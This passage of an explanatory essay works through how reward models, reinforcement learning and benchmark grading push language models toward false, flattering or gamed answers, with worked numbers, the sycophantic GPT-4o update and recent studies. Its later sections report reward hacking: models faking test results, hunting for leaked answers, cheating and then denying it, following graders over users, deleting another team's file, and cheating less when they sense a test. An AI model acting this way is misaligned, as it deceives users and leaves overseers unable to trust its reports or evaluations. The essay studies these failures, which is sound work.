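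These invented birthdays are estimation errors. A model that matched the distribution of completely true text would never produce a false statement, but learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data. More text therefore reduces errors about birthdays, but it doesn't correct superstitions that the text keeps repeating.

### From pairwise choices to scores

To train a reward model, people compare two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and choose one. The reward model gives each response a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the two scores into a predicted probability that a rater will choose A:

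P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so the derivation for next tokens also applies here, with two outcomes instead of many. If a share p of raters choose A, the expected loss is lowest when P(A) = p. Solving for the difference in scores gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is the log-odds of the raters' preference.

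Suppose A is a confident answer with a false detail, B is a cautious and correct one, and 80% of raters choose A. Expected loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the reward model scores A higher than B by ln 4, or about 1.39. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and scoring B higher by 1.39 gives a loss of 1.33, so training moves the scores away from the correct ranking. The 2025 paper *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference.

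Random mistakes by raters do less damage than preferences the raters share. If all raters preferred the correct answer but clicked the wrong button one time in five, the difference would again be 1.39, but in favour of the correct answer.

The formula also limits which preferences the scores can match. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, so the scores imply that 94% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 70%, no set of scores can match all three comparisons. A larger reward model would have the same problem, because the limit comes from the formula.

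Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the majority's preference. If the only aim is a high average score, the best policy is to give answer A every time, although a fifth of the raters prefer B. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, equal to a constant β times the average of ln(new probability/old probability). If the earlier model was equally likely to give either answer, the best policy under this penalty favours A by odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. These odds are 4 to 1 when β = 1, the same as among the raters, and about a million to 1 when β = 0.1.

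### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare language models encourage false answers. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the instructions. An answer that is correct with probability c has an expected score of

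c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, though the paper mistakenly gives it as 2.

Suppose that two models take a test of 100 questions, and both know the answers to 60. On the other 40, the first model answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and is right a quarter of the time, so it gives 10 more correct answers and 30 false ones. Their scores are:

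| Penalty for a wrong answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | 60 | 40 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | 60 | −20 |

Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. The scoring rules show which behaviour gets the highest score, but not how much such tests influence training. GPT-4 provides some related evidence. On multiple-choice questions, its base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning made the match worse.

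A test can also reward uninformative answers. A model that answered "No comment" to every question in TruthfulQA would be perfectly truthful by the benchmark's definition, so Lin and colleagues also measured how informative the answers were. The right penalty for a false answer depends on how much harm it does, and a false answer about medication can do more harm than one in a pub quiz.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

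On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

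A small shift in the weights of the reward signals can change which answer earns more reward. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.2 points. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted positively. Those reactions were weak evidence, because a trial that measures whether users like the responses can't reveal the harm of rewarding responses that users like. For the same reason, accurate cost predictions for new patients didn't reveal the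 error in the health-care algorithm.

OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones the company wanted it to have. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

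OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the explanation doesn't isolate the effect of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. Fortune reports that a hacker found changes to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that could have contributed. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over such problems, even when user trials look good.

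### Passing the test without doing the task

When language models write code, the reward often comes from automatic tests instead of people. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem passes the tests 20% of the time, while a program that fakes the expected results passes 95%. If passing earns 1 point, faking has the higher expected reward. Researchers call this kind of faking reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the written reasoning of an OpenAI model during training. The reasoning includes the observation that the tests only checked what the program returned, and a decision to return success immediately whenever the input was empty.

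Models also try such shortcuts where they can't succeed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, gave leading models hard programming problems in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still searched for it in the project's history, in the version-control system's stored data and elsewhere on the computer. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but observing finished models can't show how they acquired the habit. The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in the institute's test cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

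In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and another party, such as the user, who prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the first copy then uses the first style more often than the second copy does, the model is following the grader rather than the other party.

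This difference grew during reinforcement learning, while comparisons between parties other than the grader changed little. In a late version, whether the model broke a promise to its supervisor also depended strongly on the documents' description of what the grader rewarded. In another test, a late version answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

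To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards. In one, the difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. It rose much less in a second model, which had learned to hack less thoroughly. The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves.

Rates of reward hacking differ widely between current models. The AI safety company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a review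 of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says its models' behaviour probably improved because of updated training environments, but adds that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

A model may cheat less in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, that added a line to a prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark. With the line added, cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

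### Moving the training target

Some researchers expect these problems to become easier to fix as models improve. To predict text well, a model has to track what people mean as well as what they write, and who believes what. A capable base model may therefore already represent the behaviour people want, and modest further training may be enough to make the model produce it.

Some evidence supports this. GPT-3 answered more truthfully when its prompt encouraged it to, without any change to its weights. Kalai and colleagues cite studies showing that a model's internal activity helps to predict whether its answers are correct. Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 to judge whether answers to their questions were true, and its judgments matched those of humans 90–96% of the time. This last result is weaker evidence, because the smaller model could have learned the right answers from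 its training data, which included true and false answers to the same questions.

Developers can also change the target. They can use better labels, such as scores that penalise wrong answers more than "I don't know". They can write down principles and have a model rate responses against them, so that the ratings depend less on what users happen to like. They can also help raters find mistakes. Suppose that raters who see a list of factual errors choose a confident, false answer over the correct one 30% of the time instead of 80%. The best difference in scores then changes from 1.39 in favour of the false answer to 0.85 in favour of the correct one, so the same training procedure now rewards the correct answer.

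Training of this kind can have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training scenarios didn't cover, and the improvement persisted when people tried to undermine it. In Anthropic's experiments, described alongside CoinRun, the effects of training on advice about ethical dilemmas also carried over to very different situations.

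But a model that represents what people mean doesn't necessarily act on it. The o3 version that answered 4 set aside the request for an odd number, even though its written reasoning showed that it had understood the request. A more capable model may understand both its users and its graders better, and where the two conflict, reinforcement learning favours what the grader rewards. Benchmarks can't fully show how far training has solved this, because a model that has learned to please graders may also do well on them.

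The optimistic view therefore depends on evidence about particular data, rewards and training methods. Some of that evidence is encouraging, but none of it comes from universality, because a large enough transformer can represent a flattering assistant as well as an honest one.
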